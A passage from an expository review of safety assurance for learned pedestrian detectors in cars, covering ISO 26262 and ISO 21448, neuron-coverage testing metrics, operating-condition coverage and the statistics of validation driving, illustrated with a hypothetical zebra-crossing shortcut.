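ISO 26262 assumes that developers can remove every software error they know about, but they normally ship a trained detector with known errors on its test set. Salay and Czarnecki's adaptation accepts a maximum error rate that depends on the ASIL, and adds protective measures in the surrounding architecture when training cannot achieve that rate. This is a significant change because the original standard relies on rigorous development and sets no error rate for software.

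Participants in the Swedish workshops asked whether they could treat misclassifications like hardware failures, for which ISO 26262 sets numerical targets. The comparison is misleading because random hardware failures happen at unpredictable times, whereas a network with fixed weights gives the same output every time it receives the same image. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 of every 100 frames. If the misses were random and independent, the chance of missing ten frames in a row would be 1 in 10²⁰. But if the network misses people in wheelchairs, it may well miss the same person in all ten.

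Redundancy is also less effective when two networks tend to make the same errors. Duplicating hardware channels helps a great deal because channels that fail at random rarely fail together. Radlak and colleagues give the example of a lane detector whose two networks had similar architectures, learned from the same data and were prone to errors on the same images. They recommend replacing one network with a different architecture or another kind of algorithm. Salay and colleagues doubted that more or better training data alone could ever bring the error rate low enough at a high ASIL, and concluded that the standard must require fault tolerance. A second sensor that stops the car when the network misses somebody reduces the risk, but the network's unintended behaviour remains.

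### A test passed for the wrong reason

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 990 of them on zebra crossings. One network depends on the stripes, so it finds those 990 and misses the other ten. Another responds only to people and misses ten who are partly hidden. Both have a detection rate of 99%, but the first would miss almost every pedestrian on a street without crossings.

Salay and Czarnecki write that passing or failing a test for the wrong reason "is a form of unintended functionality". On that view, the first network has unintended functionality even though its detection rate matches the second's. Passing for the wrong reason seldom causes trouble with hand-written code, because an engineer can read the code to see why a test passed. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose that the standard also require developers to check the reason behind each test result and to show that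 every feature the model uses is causally related to its output. A pedestrian detector, for example, could not use an image's average brightness, however well brightness predicted pedestrians in the data.

Both additions aim at the right target, but they depend on knowing which features the network uses, and that is the readability obstacle again. Salay and Czarnecki warn in particular against a model trained to justify its answers as a person might, because its explanations need not reflect how it reached them. (How far tools for interpreting networks can supply this evidence is a matter of its own.)

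### Partial specifications

Developers who cannot specify pedestrians completely may still be able to say a good deal about them. A partial specification, in Salay and Czarnecki's sense, is a formal constraint that every pair of input and output must satisfy, though it may leave several outputs open for some inputs. Write F(I) for the answer, yes or no, to whether image I shows a pedestrian. They describe three useful forms:

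- A necessary condition: if F(I) = yes, then I meets the condition. Their example is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall.
- A sufficient condition: if I meets the condition, then F(I) = yes. Their example is an upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected.
- An invariant: F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I, where g is a change that should not matter, such as shifting the picture one pixel to the right or adding snow.

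Developers can use such constraints to generate training images, shape the training, verify the finished network and monitor it on the road. For example, a monitor that rejects any "pedestrian" 3 metres tall eliminates one kind of false alarm.

The sufficient condition has a flaw that Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. It defines a pedestrian by heads, torsos, arms and legs, but nobody can specify those in pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki suggest interpretable models that represent the body as connected parts, although these models also learn partly from examples.

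The main limitation of partial specifications here is that they exclude only the unintended behaviours their writers thought of. The zebra-crossing shortcut can satisfy the height limit. It can also pass the shift test, because the stripes move with the person when the whole picture moves. An invariant in which g erases the stripes and leaves the people unchanged would expose the shortcut, but an engineer has no particular reason to write and test one without already suspecting the stripes. Meeting a partial specification is therefore good evidence against the behaviours it names, but the claim that there are no others needs different support.

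Another option is to make the safety requirement stricter until it can be specified in full. A programmed component that detects every obstacle also detects every pedestrian, so it could take over the safety-critical task while the network only refines the car's behaviour. Salay and Czarnecki call this a safety envelope. The argument from compliance is then much stronger, but it applies only to the programmed component. For emergency braking, the stricter requirement also creates a hazard, because the car would brake hard for harmless objects such as blowing rubbish.

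### Weights as data, and the code around them

A defender of ISO 26262 might argue that a neural network's weights should count as calibration data, which the standard already covers. Training leaves the program unchanged and, as Aravantinos and Diehl observe, changes only values in memory.

The classification does help developers control changes to the model. Radlak and colleagues propose that unit design end with a "frozen" model, whose weights stay fixed during testing. A developer can then record which data produced the weights and confirm that the car has the same weights the testers used. This would catch a corrupted file or an outdated version.

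Treating a network's weights as calibration data puts them under configuration control but does not make them reviewable. A reviewer can spot a wrong entry in a table of braking thresholds by knowing what the value should be, but has no correct value to compare a weight against. Even the weights of a good network would not provide one, because two networks can behave alike with very different weights.

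The standard works much better on the programs around the weights. The inference code, which runs the network in the car, has an exact specification, which is to multiply, add and apply the fixed functions in the stated order. Reviewers can read it, and coverage analysis means the same thing as it does for any other program. Radlak and colleagues also stress back-to-back testing, in which engineers give the same images to the network in its training environment and to the version that will run in the vehicle, then compare the outputs. If the vehicle's code swaps the camera's red and blue channels, the outputs will differ. Salay and Czarnecki had judged back-to-back testing inapplicable to learned components, which seems too pessimistic.

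The training code is harder, because an error in a training framework can affect the weights without a visible trace. ISO 26262 has rules for qualifying software tools, but Radlak and colleagues expect them to be troublesome for tools this complex. Even a training program with no faults can produce the shortcut, because weights that respond to zebra stripes fit the training images well.

### Tracing requirements to the data

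Because a network's weights come from its training data, engineers can try to link requirements to the data rather than to the weights. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) treats the training data as an implicit part of the specification and therefore proposes validating it. Validation is clearly worthwhile, but if the data specifies the behaviour and most pedestrians in the images are on zebra crossings, a network that relies on the stripes to detect them arguably conforms to its specification.

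Aravantinos and Diehl propose a "domain coverage model", a document that divides a detector's environment into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image must link to a part, and each part to a requirement. If far too many images link to one part, the division is probably too coarse, and if almost none do, it is probably too fine. A pedestrian detector can learn to rely on crossing stripes when its training images show few pedestrians away from crossings. A domain coverage model that separated streets with crossings from streets without them would show this shortage before anyone trained a network.

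The proposal has had a mixed reception. SAFECOMP rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the reviews with it. One reviewer objected that linking requirements to data gives no confidence that the trained network will meet the requirements. The reviewer is right, and the links also depend on dividing the data into the right categories. *PCICF* (2025), which presents a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, mentions detection algorithms that ignore people on skateboards because they move faster than the pedestrians in the training data. A team that had sorted its images by street type, weather and clothing could have filled every category and still missed this problem.

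Radlak and colleagues went further and fitted the work on data into the documents that ISO 26262 already requires. The software safety requirements would specify the number and type of images, the labelling rules and the network's performance metrics. In their lane-detection example, two people label each image independently and a third labels a random 10%. They argue that this lets companies start immediately within a familiar process, but they call the proposal preliminary and say that full validation would require developing a system from the requirements onwards. The proposal shows that a team could complete the standard's documents for a learned component, but it doesn't show that the completed documents would justify confidence in that component.

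*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) makes performance requirements more precise by attaching an explicit set of operating conditions to each one. In its example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions under all the listed conditions. Testers can then examine the results condition by condition and trace each failure to a requirement. But a detector with the zebra-crossing shortcut could meet this requirement perfectly, because the requirement does not cover streets without a crossing.

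*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) addresses the gap between the safety objectives of the whole system and the performance that the model needs. It cites a survey of ways to specify safety requirements for learned components, but the survey does not specifically address how to derive those requirements from the system's objectives. The paper also describes earlier work that used human vision as the reference. If a change to an image doesn't affect how well people see, it should not affect the network either. This way of choosing invariants is attractive because it needs no definition of a pedestrian. Erasing the stripes would qualify as such a change, since people would still recognise the pedestrian, but it would be tested only if somebody included it among the changes to try.

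Testing in a simulator can also avoid the need for the definition. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) evaluates a method for developing requirements on an automated braking system much like the one here, with a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional brake controller. The example is appealing partly because its safety requirements are explicit and usable in simulation. The simulator records where it placed each pedestrian, so a tester doesn't have to define a pedestrian in pixels to check whether the car stopped in time. The check covers only the people and streets that somebody modelled, and a car that stops because of the stripes also passes.

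## Can test coverage inside the network reveal unintended behaviour?

Coverage tools for hand-written code list the lines that no test has run, so that someone can check them for unintended behaviour. Since 2017, researchers have tried to get a similar list from neural networks by recording which neurons the tests activate. Such a list would be useful for the pedestrian detector, because nobody can tell what it does by reading its weights.

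### One image runs nearly all the code

The program that runs a detector executes the same instructions for a crowded crossing as for an empty motorway, so the first test image covers almost all of its code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured this on 15 networks, including three that steer a car from camera images. A single random input ran every line of code for most of the networks, and ten inputs were enough for all of them. Full code coverage of the inference program therefore provides no evidence about the weights.

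MC/DC, the most demanding metric in ISO 26262, does little better. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* argues that it is either trivial or intractable, depending on the function that each neuron applies to its sum. With a smooth function such as the arctangent, the code contains no decisions, so one test satisfies MC/DC. With the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, each neuron contains an if-then-else. The paper calls MC/DC intractable in this case because the possible combinations of branches grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but MC/DC does not require testing every combination. Each decision has only one condition, so it needs just two tests, one for each outcome, and the same few inputs can test many neurons at once.

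### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input has activated. Let N be the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs, out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x, and t a threshold that the tester chooses. With vertical bars for the number of members in a set,

NCov(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

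*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the network's version of statement coverage. Neuron coverage can differ between test sets with equal code coverage. The ten inputs that ran all the code activated no more than 34% of the neurons in any network, and less than 4% in the three steering networks.

The metric is based on the idea that each neuron tends to learn its own feature, so counting neurons is a rough way to count learned rules. To check this, Pei and colleagues compared which neurons pairs of images activated in a 268-neuron network that reads handwritten digits. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 46. The difference supports the idea, but images of different digits still shared more than half of their active neurons.

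Measured coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) count a neuron as covered once its sum is not negative. By that definition, a few images from the training data can reach 100% coverage. With a threshold of 0.75, after rescaling, Pei and colleagues got only 58% to 84% from all 10,000 images in the standard test set of digits. No requirement on a pedestrian detector would determine which threshold is right.

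Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, made the measure finer. They record each neuron's lowest and highest output over the training data and divide the range between them into k equal sections. Two of their criteria are:

- k-multisection neuron coverage = (sections that some test reaches, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)
- neuron boundary coverage = (neurons that some test takes above their highest training output + neurons that some test takes below their lowest) / (2 × |N|)

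A third criterion, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only the neurons whose activation exceeds the upper boundary in at least one test, and divides by |N|. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

On a digit-recognition network with 148 neurons, the 10,000 test images reached 39.7% of the sections when each neuron had 10,000 of them (k = 10,000), and 9.1% of the boundary regions. The 39.7% is better than it sounds, because an image can reach at most one section per neuron, so full coverage would have needed every image to land in a different section of every neuron.

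### MC/DC for pairs of neurons

Sun and colleagues adapt MC/DC to networks by treating a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision. (They also allow groups of neurons.) A neuron switches between two inputs if it is on for one and off for the other. Their closest counterpart to MC/DC is sign-sign coverage. A pair of neurons (i, j) counts as covered if the test set contains two inputs between which

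1. neuron i switches,
2. no other neuron in the same layer as i switches, and
3. neuron j switches.

Coverage is the number of covered pairs divided by the total number of pairs. Three variants accept a large change in a neuron's value instead of a switch. In sign-value coverage, for instance, neuron i switches alone, and neuron j changes its value substantially without switching. The tester decides what counts as substantial, and Sun and colleagues admit that their own choices are experimental.

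These criteria are much harder to satisfy than neuron coverage. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates a tool on a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The tool's first new test raised sign-sign coverage from zero to 0.00086%, and after ten attempts coverage had reached 0.0034%. If the first test covered a single pair, there were about 116,000 pairs to cover. However, Sun and colleagues used an optimiser to construct inputs and reached between 86.7% and 100% coverage on ten networks that classify digits, each with a few hundred neurons.

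### A fault that full neuron coverage misses

A small example shows why activating every neuron is not enough. Suppose a network should output max(0, x), which means x itself when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Training has produced this instead:

output = h1 − 3·h2 + 6·h3 − 3·h4

where h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 3), h3 = ReLU(x − 4) and h4 = ReLU(x − 5). A tester tries the inputs −1, 1 and 6.

| Input x | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Output | Correct output |
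|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 (not tested) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

All three tests pass. Each neuron is off in one test and on in another, so neuron coverage with a threshold of zero is 100%. If the program implements ReLU as an if statement, branch coverage and MC/DC are also complete. Yet the network is wrong for every input between 3 and 5. For an input of 4, it outputs 1 instead of 4.

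The fault occurs with *combinations* of active neurons that the tests never produced. An input's activation pattern is the set of neurons it switches on. Four neurons could in principle form 2⁴ = 16 patterns, but only five can occur here, because the neurons switch on in order as x grows. The tests reached three. The other two are "h1 and h2 on", for inputs between 3 and 4, and "h1, h2 and h3 on", for inputs between 4 and 5. Those are the two faulty stretches, so covering every reachable pattern would have required a test input in each.

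Sign-value coverage would also have led the tester there. To cover the pair of h2 and the output, the tester needs two inputs between which only h2 switches, and one of them must lie between 3 and 4. Sign-sign coverage would not have helped, because the output never goes below zero, so no test can switch it.

A test can cover a pattern and still not reveal the fault. The input 3.01 covers the first missing pattern, but its output is 2.98, and a tester might mistake the error for rounding.

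Sun and colleagues consider full pattern coverage computationally intractable and compare it to covering every path through a program. A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, so even a digit network with 52 neurons could have up to about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. Many of those patterns may be impossible, as 11 of the 16 above were, but working out which ones is a hard problem.

Ma and colleagues recorded a much coarser pattern, noting only the most active neuron in each layer, on two large networks that classify photographs. On each network, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different patterns. When almost every new photograph produces a new pattern, the list of patterns not yet seen hardly gets shorter. An engineer could not go through that list like a list of unexecuted lines of code, and its entries would not describe any behaviour to compare with a requirement.

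### Does higher coverage go with more faults found?

An incomplete coverage measure could still be useful if test sets with higher coverage find more faults. In most experiments on this, a fault means an adversarial example, which is an image altered so slightly that people see no relevant difference, but the network changes its answer.

Ma and colleagues found that adding adversarial images to an ordinary test set raised coverage. One attack method raised neuron boundary coverage on the digit network with 148 neurons from 9.1% to 16.2%, and strong neuron activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. Another raised boundary coverage on one of the photograph networks from 4.1% to 11.5%. Ma and colleagues concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of detecting defects. But the enlarged sets had twice as many images as the originals, and extra images can only raise these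 measures. The result also shows only that images known to cause errors reach new internal states. A tester needs to know whether images that reach new states tend to cause errors.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short paper with preliminary experiments, disputes that second claim. It reports that adversarial examples are spread throughout the space that the criteria divide up, while natural images occupy very little of it. If so, a search for adversarial examples will succeed almost anywhere, and coverage contributes little to that success. The paper attributes the faults found in earlier work to the "adversary-oriented search". *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title.

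The most direct test is in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), where Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues modified two well-known algorithms for generating adversarial examples to reward higher neuron coverage. In most configurations, test sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained less natural-looking images, and led the network to spread its answers less evenly over the possible classes.

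This is strong evidence against maximising neuron coverage, but weaker evidence against using coverage to notice gaps, because the added coverage term competes with the search for errors and may make it less effective. A defender of coverage could accept the result and still treat very low coverage as a warning about a test set.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, studied whether coverage helps developers improve a network. According to a summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they generated images with a coverage-guided tool and retrained networks on them. The coverage measures went up, but the quality of the networks did not improve accordingly. The tool was also less effective than projected gradient descent, a standard attack that changes an image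 step by step to increase the network's error and does not use coverage.

Researchers have since tried to repair the measure with new criteria. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, which assesses a whole layer at once using the covariance matrix of its outputs, a table of how much each neuron's output varies and which outputs rise and fall together. This addresses one problem from the four-neuron example, where looking at the neurons one at a time could not reveal the fault. The criterion also performed well in experiments.

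Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, observe that Neural Coverage breaks two principles that coverage measures normally follow: adding a test should never lower the coverage, and running the same tests in a different order should not change it. They also question the evidence for Neural Coverage's performance, because the experiments relied on a "ground truth" ranking of test sets from better to worse that may not be sound. The first objection matters a good deal for a safety case, because a figure that can change when the same tests are reordered is not a record of what those tests have exercised.

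The analogy with code is still popular. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) observes that testers are more likely to find a problem when they run more of a program's statements, and proposes using neuron activity to judge whether the inputs have covered "all possible cases". But in the four-neuron network, the tests switched every neuron on and off and still missed two of the five cases.

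### Coverage as a way to generate tests

The better argument for these measures is that they help engineers produce test inputs they would not have thought of. Pei and colleagues' tool starts from an image on which several networks agree. It then changes the image to maximise

(the other networks' confidence in the original answer) − λ₁ × (one chosen network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated)

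The first two terms reward disagreement between the networks, so nobody has to label the new image, and the last term rewards higher neuron coverage. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. From 2,000 starting images, the tool found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of the three steering networks. In one case, a network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, towards the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. This is clearly unintended behaviour, and it is useful to find it before the car is on the road.

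The contribution of coverage to this success is harder to see. Pei and colleagues ran the search on digits three times with the coverage term and three times without it:

| Run | Disagreements without coverage term | With it | Average change to the image without coverage term | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

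Adding the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements the search found. Pei and colleagues argue that this number is a poor measure, since slight changes to one bad image can produce many more disagreements with the same cause. They prefer to measure diversity by the pixel-by-pixel distance between the new images and the originals, which increased with the coverage term. Their argument is reasonable, but pixel distance is a crude measure of whether disagreements have different causes.

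Other defenders make more modest claims. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports several coverage measures side by side, so that engineers can compare them and look into the network during testing. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) uses the components that matter most to the network's decisions to assess the semantic variety of a test set. Either could help a team notice that its test images are too similar.

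Neuron coverage would not expose the zebra-crossing shortcut. If some of the detector's neurons respond to the stripes, they are active from the first few tests onwards, because most of the pedestrians in the test images are on crossings. Any coverage tool would mark them as covered, and the tests would pass. The test-track routine in the braking code was suspicious because nothing had run it, whereas the shortcut is at work in nearly every test. Searching for disagreements may fail as well, because several networks trained on the same streets could all have learned to use the stripes. (Behaviour that stays dormant until a planted trigger appears is a different case.)

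### Covering the operating conditions

Another approach drops the inside of the network and measures how much of the operational design domain the tests have covered. Europe's aviation regulator expects this of learned components, and Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, work out a procedure for it. Engineers list the parameters that describe the operating conditions and merge those that describe much the same thing. They remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety, and divide the range of each remaining parameter into bins. The coverage is then

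r = (required combinations of bins that contain at least one test) / (all required combinations of bins)

and Stefani and colleagues accept only r = 1. If the result is lower, the procedure produces a list of the missing combinations, and engineers turn these into new tests.

They tried it on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Five variables describe an encounter: the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. The chosen bins give 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9, or about 55 million, combinations. Holding the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice fixed reduced this to 192,000.

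Stefani and colleagues then used physical limits to rule out 60% of those combinations. For example, the aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 533 feet in 10 seconds. If the two are 10 seconds from their closest point, and a near-collision means coming within 100 feet, a height difference above 633 feet cannot lead to one. They also dropped encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart. That left 76,416 combinations.

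The 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which nobody had designed with coverage in mind, covered 2,001 of the required combinations, or 2.62%. A very large number of tests can evidently leave most of the operating conditions untested. An engineer can act on this shortfall because it is expressed as specific missing combinations.

The figure of 76,416 also depends on earlier decisions. Fixing two of the variables produced by far the largest reduction, so even full coverage would not include encounters in which the other aircraft is climbing.

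For the pedestrian detector, a team might choose 10 distances, 6 levels of light, 4 kinds of weather, 8 walking directions, and streets with or without a crossing. That makes 3,840 combinations, half of them without a crossing. A million test images taken at crossings would leave coverage at 50% or less, and testers could see from the list of gaps that they needed images of streets without crossings, where the shortcut fails. If nobody had thought to include crossings as a parameter, there would be 1,920 combinations, and images taken only at crossings could bring coverage to 100%.

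In VerticalCAS, engineers divide the numbers that the system works with into bins, but a camera image contains far more than five or ten parameters can describe. Two images in the same bin may therefore differ in many ways that affect the network. Stefani and colleagues stress that a covered bin shows only that somebody tested the region, since one test is enough to cover it. They also point out that covering the input parameters does not guarantee even coverage of the network's internal representations. Their method leaves out purely categorical parameters, such as types of clothing, which need separate treatment.

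Coverage of operating conditions restores the part of the original inference that concerns the requirements. An engineer can check whether the tests include every listed condition in which the detector has to work, and identify any that are missing. But a neural network still has no equivalent of the unexecuted lines of code in conventional software, which can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to list.

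## What does ISO 21448 add, and how much testing would its argument need?

ISO 26262 does not deal well with a pedestrian detector's known misses. ISO 21448 allows some to remain and addresses how much harm they do. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) quotes the standard's ultimate goal as an argument that the residual risk from hazardous scenarios "is sufficiently low". The claim is therefore that any unintended functionality creates no unreasonable risk, not that the system has none.

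To support that claim with a number, the developer has to show that failures are rare, and showing that a failure rate is very low takes an enormous amount of testing.

Regulations also refer to ISO 21448. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in the standard, and a German regulation on autonomous vehicles treats compliance with it as enough for a state-of-the-art safety assessment, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023).

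### Four kinds of scenario

A scenario is a short sequence of events on the road, such as a child running out from behind a parked van as the car approaches. ISO 21448 calls it hazardous if it causes the car to behave hazardously. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For the pedestrian detector, the four areas might contain these examples:

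| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult uses a zebra crossing in daylight, and tests show that the detector finds her | A man walks in front of a low sun, and tests show that the detector often misses him |
| Unknown | A woman crosses carrying a ladder, which nobody has considered, but the detector would find her | Somebody steps off the kerb where there are no stripes, and nobody knows that the network relies on them |

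Developers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios one by one and change the system until the risk is acceptable. They can't do this for the unknown ones, so they need statistical tests to show that such scenarios are rare enough. Any they discover during testing are then handled like the known ones. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One unknown scenario that happens every day can matter more than a thousand that rarely happen.

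The sorting applies to scenarios, so it reveals little about the behaviour inside the network. The network uses the zebra-crossing shortcut whenever somebody is on a crossing, but the shortcut does no harm there, and those scenarios count as known and not hazardous. A team could even make the last scenario in the table safe without ever learning about the shortcut, by adding a radar that detects people where there are no stripes.

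### The search for triggering conditions

Analysis under ISO 21448 starts with hazards at the level of the whole car, which here come from false braking and from failing to brake. The standard doesn't assign an ASIL. Analysts keep every hazard unless people can generally control it or it causes no harm. False braking stays on the list because it can lead to a rear-end collision, which is harmful and not generally controllable. Putze and colleagues object that the standard gives no general reason for leaving out how often the car is exposed to the danger, or for reducing severity and controllability to yes or no.

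Analysts then search systematically for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that activate them. They can reason forwards from a component's limits to their consequences, or backwards from an accident to its possible causes. They can also use accident records and experience from earlier cars. For the detector, they might list low sun, a wet lens, dark clothing at night, people half hidden by parked cars, and people in wheelchairs.

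The analysts then estimate how the car would respond to each condition. If a response is unacceptable, engineers change the system, for example by improving a sensor, restricting the feature to certain speeds or handing control back to the driver. The analysis then starts again with the new design. When no unacceptable response remains, the team tests the known scenarios and searches for unknown ones.

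All of this depends on somebody thinking of the right conditions, and people can miss even a common one. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. The system was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

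ISO 21448 did not yet exist, but in its terms the design had an insufficiency of specification, and a person crossing away from a crosswalk, as people do every day, was part of the triggering condition. The zebra-crossing shortcut could cause a similar crash. A reviewer could have noticed the gap by reading Uber's design, which had no category for such pedestrians, but when training produces the same gap, there is no document that would reveal it.

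### How much risk is acceptable?

Before testing, the developer sets an acceptance criterion, which states the level of risk that counts as reasonable. ISO (2022) allows qualitative criteria as well as numbers. Several principles can justify a number:

- The new system is at least as safe as comparable systems already in use.
- It prevents more harm than it causes.
- It adds little to the risk of death that people already face.
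- Its risk is as low as developers can reasonably make it.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's own example, which happens to be emergency braking. The benchmark is that false braking must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. With M for the total distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A for the number of rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

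B = M / A

As an illustration, if a country's drivers covered 1,000 billion km a year and had 200,000 rear-end collisions, B would be 5 million km. The developer can then add a safety factor, for example by allowing one false braking event per 10 million km.

This benchmark is strict because most false braking doesn't end in a collision, but it is also lenient because it compares the system with all rear-end collisions, including those that emergency braking couldn't prevent.

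A criterion can also work backwards from harm. The standard's annex multiplies the rate of hazardous behaviour by three probabilities:

acceptable rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(exposed) × P(not controllable) × P(severe)

Suppose that society accepts one severe injury from false braking per 100 million hours. If another car is close behind in a tenth of cases, its driver fails to react in a tenth of those, and a tenth of the resulting collisions are severe, then the acceptable rate of false braking is one per 100,000 hours. Testing for that rate takes about a thousandth as many hours. Putze and colleagues warn that several hazardous behaviours may lead to the same injury, so their contributions must be added. The probabilities can also depend on the system, since a car that prefers motorways, for instance, will have different traffic behind it.

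The standard doesn't require a developer to do any of these calculations. Putze and colleagues find that its "shall" statements are few and abstract, and that a developer can evaluate every risk qualitatively. The standard also suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes, but doesn't supply the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities. So nobody can infer from compliance alone what rate a developer has shown, or whether it has shown one.

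### Three divided by the rate

A validation target turns the acceptance criterion into a pass-or-fail test, such as completing a drive of a stated length with no false braking. A short calculation gives the length.

Suppose that failures happen independently and at a constant average rate R per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then

P(no failures) = e^(−RT)

The developer wants to rule out rates of r or worse. A system with a rate of exactly r would get through the test by luck with probability e^(−rT), and a worse system would have a smaller chance. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 0.05, so

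e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, which gives T ≥ ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

The last column below assumes a fleet of 1,000 test cars that each drive ten hours a day.

| Rate to rule out, per hour | Hours without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 month |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 10 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 82 years |

At an average of 50 km/h, 30 million hours is 1.5 billion km. To pass the test, a system must have no failures in that time. A system three times as good as required would have one failure on average, and only a 37% chance of passing. It would need to be ten times as good as required to have a 74% chance.

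If a failure occurs, the developer can't simply keep driving until the results look better. Betschinske and colleagues explain that this gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. The developer could decide beforehand to allow one failure, but the required testing then rises to about 4.7/r, or 47 million hours.

A lower confidence level makes the test much shorter. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard's example uses 67%, and the standard sets no minimum. At 67%, the required test length is about 1.1/r, but a system that fails at exactly r, the rate the developer wants to rule out, would pass one time in three. A validation target therefore means little unless the developer also states the confidence level.

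### What the calculation assumes

The formula isn't specific to neural networks and doesn't require access to the weights, which makes it attractive for a component that nobody can interpret. It is valid only if the hours of testing are independent, resemble real use and are all on the same unchanged system.

Trips are not independent when a fleet keeps encountering the same situations. A thousand cars with the same network have the same blind spots, and if they drive past the same bus stop every morning, the thousandth trip adds little new evidence.

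The match with real use is harder to establish. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, states the criterion as a weighted average. Let P(i) be the probability of meeting input i in the operational design domain. The system is acceptably safe if

(total P(i) of inputs where the output meets its guarantee) / (total P(i) of all inputs within the stated assumptions) ≥ AC

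where AC is the lowest acceptable probability of a good output. A test set gives every input the same weight. That would be harmless if failures were equally likely everywhere, but Burton points out that they are not, and that nobody can fully know P for something as complex as driving.

The zebra-crossing shortcut shows how large the error can be. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of people on crossings and 5% of people elsewhere. If 90% of the test encounters are on crossings, the measured miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. If only half of the encounters in real use are on crossings, the true rate is 2.55%, more than four times as high. Even millions of independent tests with the same mix of encounters would not correct this error.

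ISO 21448 requires test data that approximates the real world well, but Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, observe that it gives no practical guidance on how to collect such data. They added images to two existing test sets, one for recognising stop signs and one for finding railway tracks. They chose the images using measures of data quality, such as how many combinations of conditions the images cover. Measured performance fell in both cases although the networks had not changed, so the original scores had depended partly on what was missing from the test sets. A set full of deliberately difficult images doesn't match normal driving either, so it is better for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen.

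### What retraining does to the evidence

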